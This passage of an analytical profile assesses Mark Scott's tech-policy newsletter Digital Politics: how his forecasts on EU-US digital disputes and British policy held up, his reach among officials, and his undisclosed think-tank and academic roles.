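The proposal on competition has aged worst. By January 2026 Scott was describing Europe's enforcement of competition rules as a bigger source of conflict with Washington than the argument over free speech. He had written in December that the Trump administration didn't oppose all regulation and was pursuing its own cases against big technology companies, but objected to foreigners regulating American ones. This is a persuasive account of American policy, but it means agreeing on the problem was never enough for Europe and the United States to cooperate.

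The prospects for standards look little better. In the same January edition he wrote that Washington had turned away from international negotiations over how the internet is run, leaving China to fill the gap. Mobile network standards are negotiated separately, but the change suggests little interest in technical diplomacy. Child safety has made the most progress. A House subcommittee debated 19 child-safety bills in December 2025, and by June 2026 the G7 countries, including the United States, had agreed on voluntary commitments to protect children online.

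In January, Scott also forecast that the US would "almost certainly" connect the EU's digital rules with the trade war. It had been doing so since at least July 2025, when he reported that the Trump administration was threatening tariffs against countries with online safety laws. His riskier prediction was that the US would act on its threats, perhaps by raising tariffs on European goods. Brussels would then have to choose between its laws and the interests of French cheese makers and German car-parts manufacturers.

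The threats continued. Quaritsch, writing after the DSA had been fully in force for two years, said the US administration was threatening trade retaliation if the EU fined platforms, and worried that American companies now had less reason to cooperate. But Scott had already seen such threats in 2025. His forecast would be confirmed only if Washington raised a tariff because of a digital law, and in March 2026 he was still writing about that as a prospect. By then the US had punished its critics in another way, by imposing visa restrictions on five European researchers and former officials.

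It is also hard to tell how much the threats have affected enforcement. The Commission fined X in December 2025 despite them. But its two preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 are a poor test of whether it will defy them, because TikTok's parent company is Chinese.

### Britain without a plan

Scott is harsher about Britain, his own country, than about Brussels or Washington, where he can at least see a "somewhat coherent argument". In *Postcard from London* (January 2025), he asked what Britain was trying to achieve with its technology policy and answered that he didn't know.

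Scott's best example was the competition regulator. On January 14 it opened an investigation into Google under the new powers he admires. Days later it named an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had previously been an executive at Amazon and whose brief was to promote growth. The finance minister had suggested that Gurr's predecessor did not share the government's strategic direction. Scott also pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which had hired leading experts but had little power to make companies submit their models for testing.

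He proposed three remedies. Britain should implement its existing online safety and competition laws so well that other countries would copy them, and let companies test new products there under supervision. It should use public money and incentives for pension funds to keep successful technology companies from moving to the United States. It should also keep its digital rules despite American pressure.

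By June 2026 Scott thought "none of these proposals landed". Singapore had taken the role he wanted for Britain as a centre for regulatory technology, and most British technology companies still listed in the US or sold themselves to American rivals. He stood by the advice and blamed political inertia under both main parties.

This verdict is too harsh on the third remedy. In June 2025 he had told paying subscribers that the UK had become the second place in the world to require access to social media data, the reform he cares about most. He also reported that the UK was expanding its online safety investigations, and its competition regulator later designated Google under the new powers. Britain may lack the overall vision he wants, but it did not give up on its rules. The failure is clearer on investment, where he could point to companies still leaving.

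## How far does it reach policymakers, and how independent is it?

Policymakers probably read Digital Politics, and Scott has good access to them, but there is no evidence that the newsletter has changed a decision. Scott says British governments took up none of his proposals. The newsletter is independent in that no employer publishes it, but Scott works for a think tank that tries to shape the EU laws he judges, and he doesn't usually mention this in the newsletter.

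### Readers and citations

Scott does not appear to have published a subscriber count. In May 2025 he wrote that the newsletter "now reaches thousands of tech-savvy readers worldwide", but he was appealing for sponsors at the time, so he had a reason to make the audience sound large. He did not say how many readers paid or how many worked in government. The newsletter's entry in Ghost's directory gives no number either, though another newsletter on the same page advertises more than 11,100 readers.

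In March 2026 Meta paid for two messages in Scott's edition on digital sovereignty, both promoting its Brussels AI Symposium. The speakers included Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, and Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU. Meta is unlikely to have advertised such an event to a general audience, so it presumably believed that Scott had readers in Brussels policy circles. Scott also seems to think that policymakers read him. In the Paris edition he softened his criticism of the summit "before I get angry emails from French officials".

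Citations in parliamentary reports, regulators' papers or academic articles would be firmer evidence, because they would show that someone had used his work. Think tanks did cite his earlier journalism. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (2022) cites his 2019 POLITICO article on Europe's tougher stance on technology in its first footnote. The Council published that paper two years before it hired him, so it wasn't promoting a colleague. It is unclear how often such documents cite Digital Politics. The paywall may keep the number low even if officials read the newsletter closely, since writers tend to prefer sources their readers can open.

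### Evenings in London, Washington and Brussels

Scott also met readers in person at the first Marked As Urgent evening, on January 30, 2025, at Newspeak House in east London. He hosted it with Ben Whitelaw, who writes the newsletter Everything in Moderation, and Georgia Iacovou, who writes Horrific/Terrific. All three were to give short talks, followed by questions and drinks. Scott's subject was how governments were approaching AI, content moderation and industrial strategy after the changes of leadership in Washington and Brussels. The event page, Marked As Urgent's *Tech Policy in 2025* (2025), lists 123 attendees, though the figure may count registrations.

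The same three writers organised a second London evening, this time on trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. It was probably held on March 27, the date Scott had announced. According to Marked As Urgent's *What next for Trust & Safety?*, Scott was to talk about how people in the field could balance policy and politics now that some governments and platforms had turned against them.

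In Washington, Scott and Katie Harbath planned a similar evening for the week of March 10, 2025, a few blocks from the Capitol. Scott's talk was about the politics of the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, and Harbath's about the power struggle between Silicon Valley and the US government, according to Tech Policy Drinks' *How to navigate Washington, Brussels and Silicon Valley in 2025* (2025). Scott also announced a gathering in the EU quarter of Brussels on May 15 but did not name his co-host.

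All four events had waiting lists, but we don't know how many of the guests were officials. Lobbyists, researchers and other journalists also go to events like these, and a few dozen of them would have made up much of the audience at the first one.

### Access and influence

Scott's access to officials is better documented than his readership. In January 2025 he mentioned conversations with British officials and politicians. In March 2026 he based his account of the new mood in Brussels on two weeks of conversations there. He did not name the officials or say how many he spoke to, so readers have to trust his judgement of how representative they were.

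His think-tank job brings him close to more officials. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes two closed meetings held in May and June 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative, where Scott works. Each had 14 to 18 participants. They included current and former officials from the European Commission, EU countries, Britain, Canada and the United States, as well as academics, campaigners and people from industry.

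One meeting was about new EU rules that let police and prosecutors order data directly from service providers, including those based outside the EU. Participants said talks on a related EU-US agreement had been well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but were now frozen. The other meeting was about digital sovereignty, one of the newsletter's main subjects. Participants disagreed about how seriously to take the risk of an American "kill switch" for European cloud services. They also thought European governments were promising far more independence than they had budgeted for.

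The meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The discussion is useful to someone who writes about transatlantic technology policy. If Scott attended, he could have used it in the newsletter without readers knowing where it came from.

None of this shows that officials act on what Scott writes. To show that, we would need an official who credited an issue of the newsletter, or a proposal that changed in the direction Scott had recommended in an issue. Even then, other people would usually have been asking for the same change.

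Several governments have gone against his advice on the subjects he has pressed hardest. They have adopted or planned social media bans for teenagers, and the EU has moved towards the Euro stack. The Commission opened its case against TikTok over the Romanian election eight days after he argued that using the DSA this way would be a mistake. The reform he cares about most, researchers' access to platform data, has made more progress. But the EU made it law before he started the newsletter, and he was working on it at Brown while he was still at POLITICO.

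### Scott's other posts

The fellowship at Brown's Information Futures Lab lasted a year and a half, according to an old contributor page at Tech Policy Press. Scott interviewed people about data access, and Brown University says he also advised regulators and policymakers on how to improve it and worked on transatlantic partnerships to put the EU's rules into practice. He was therefore advising officials on a law he also covered as a reporter, so this kind of overlap began before Digital Politics.

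Scott joined the Atlantic Council's staff as a senior resident fellow on September 2, 2024, about four weeks after what was probably the newsletter's first issue. The Council announced that he would expand the Democracy + Tech Initiative's work on comparing digital policies, including its "leading efforts" on the DSA and the DMA. It said he would also study how to make platforms more transparent, inform good practice in AI governance, and help countries write digital policies that promote democratic values.

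By then he held two smaller academic posts, as a research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin and as a member of the international advisory board of RegulAite, a University of Amsterdam project on AI policymaking. On February 10, 2025, Tech Policy Press announced that he would also be a part-time contributing editor, advising on editorial priorities, finding new contributors and writing analysis.

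The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, also has a page about Scott, but it is only a biography and lists no role for him at the institute. He may therefore have had nothing to disclose when he recommended the institute's work on age checks in June 2026.

Scott appears to have kept these posts until at least the late summer of 2026. In August, the Atlantic Council's profile of him still listed the Council, Hertie and Amsterdam positions. He wrote for Tech Policy Press later that month, and on September 15 the Council published an article he had co-written.

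### What "independent" means here

The newsletter's opinions are Scott's own in a way they could not be at POLITICO, where an employer published his work. But he may still have a stake in what he writes about, because he works for an organisation with its own aims. DFRLab says one purpose of the Initiative is to support new leaders who can "shape policy and industry outcomes".

His two roles overlap most clearly on the DSA and the DMA, which he works on at the Council and judges in the newsletter. As a think-tank fellow who needs Commission officials to come to his meetings, he has a reason to be gentle with them. But in March 2026 he told readers that the officials enforcing the DSA were struggling to have much effect, and called it "somewhat naive" to expect European firms to flourish if the DMA loosened the big American companies' hold on the market.

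Scott has been critical, at least on Romania. His early doubts about a covert campaign there also set him apart from his colleagues at DFRLab, the part of the Atlantic Council where he works, so he clearly wasn't following an institutional position.

Scott has a more concrete interest in his campaign for data access, because it includes requests for money. *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to support research that relies on this access. Daniela Stockmann directs the Hertie centre where Scott is a fellow, and their two co-authors work at Columbia World Projects, a Columbia University initiative that connects researchers and policymakers. In the Columbia World Projects announcement, Scott urged funders to invest in the basic infrastructure "within the next six to 12 months".

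DFRLab investigates disinformation and influence operations online, so it could benefit from better access to platform data, as could researchers at Hertie. This is a good reason to examine Scott's claim, in the newsletter that same month, that funders were paying too much attention to AI. It doesn't show that he was insincere, since he was already arguing for data access at Brown.

Scott has also asked for public money. In the September 2026 article, he and Richard Woods argued that the EU's plans for digital sovereignty lacked a funded, independent body to hold the EU accountable for its technology investments. They tied the proposal to the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. If he covers the budget negotiations in the newsletter, he will be reporting on a decision he has tried to influence.

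Sponsorship raises a similar problem, but Scott is open about it. He marked the Meta edition "Supported by", labelled both of the company's messages and linked to a statement on advertising ethics. He also criticised Meta in the same issue. The company had left up an unlabelled AI-generated video of destruction in an Israeli city, although fact-checkers had debunked it and it had drawn more than 700,000 views. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company funds, ruled that this was wrong. Scott predicted that the board's wider recommendations would "likely fall on deaf ears".

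The lead essay, on Europeans' doubts about replacing American technology, suited the sponsor, Meta, better. Scott was already sceptical of the Euro stack, so Meta's money need not have changed his mind. But a company can also benefit from sponsoring a writer who already agrees with it on the subject it cares about.

Scott is less careful about disclosing his other jobs. He doesn't mention the Atlantic Council in six editions from January 2025 to June 2026, including those on Britain, the Paris summit and the mood in Brussels. In May 2025 he criticised the Commission's use of the DSA and linked to his articles for Tech Policy Press, but didn't say that he also worked on the DSA at a think tank. At the top of the hundredth edition, he advertised an online event organised by Columbia World Projects, the Hertie centre and Tech Policy Press without saying that he held posts at the last two.

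Scott lists his Council job and the newsletter together on his Bluesky profile, so he isn't hiding the connection. He may also disclose it on the newsletter's website, but someone reading a forwarded issue wouldn't see that. A sentence at the end of each edition would inform those readers too. Readers can also check whether the Council's donors include companies and governments Scott covers, and read its policy on editorial independence.

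Scott's other positions also make the newsletter better informed. Few journalists have spent a year and a half studying one part of the DSA, or have colleagues who investigate influence operations for a living. These positions help explain his access, which he might not have if he only wrote a newsletter. When re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, put him on a panel about data access in 2025, it introduced him as an Atlantic Council fellow and didn't mention the newsletter. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, does the same on its speaker page.

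Because Scott publishes in many places, his opinions can look more widely shared than they are. In February 2025 he told newsletter readers that the Paris summit was neglecting AI safety in favour of investment, and made much the same argument that month in an analysis for the Council. An official who read both might take them for two separate assessments.
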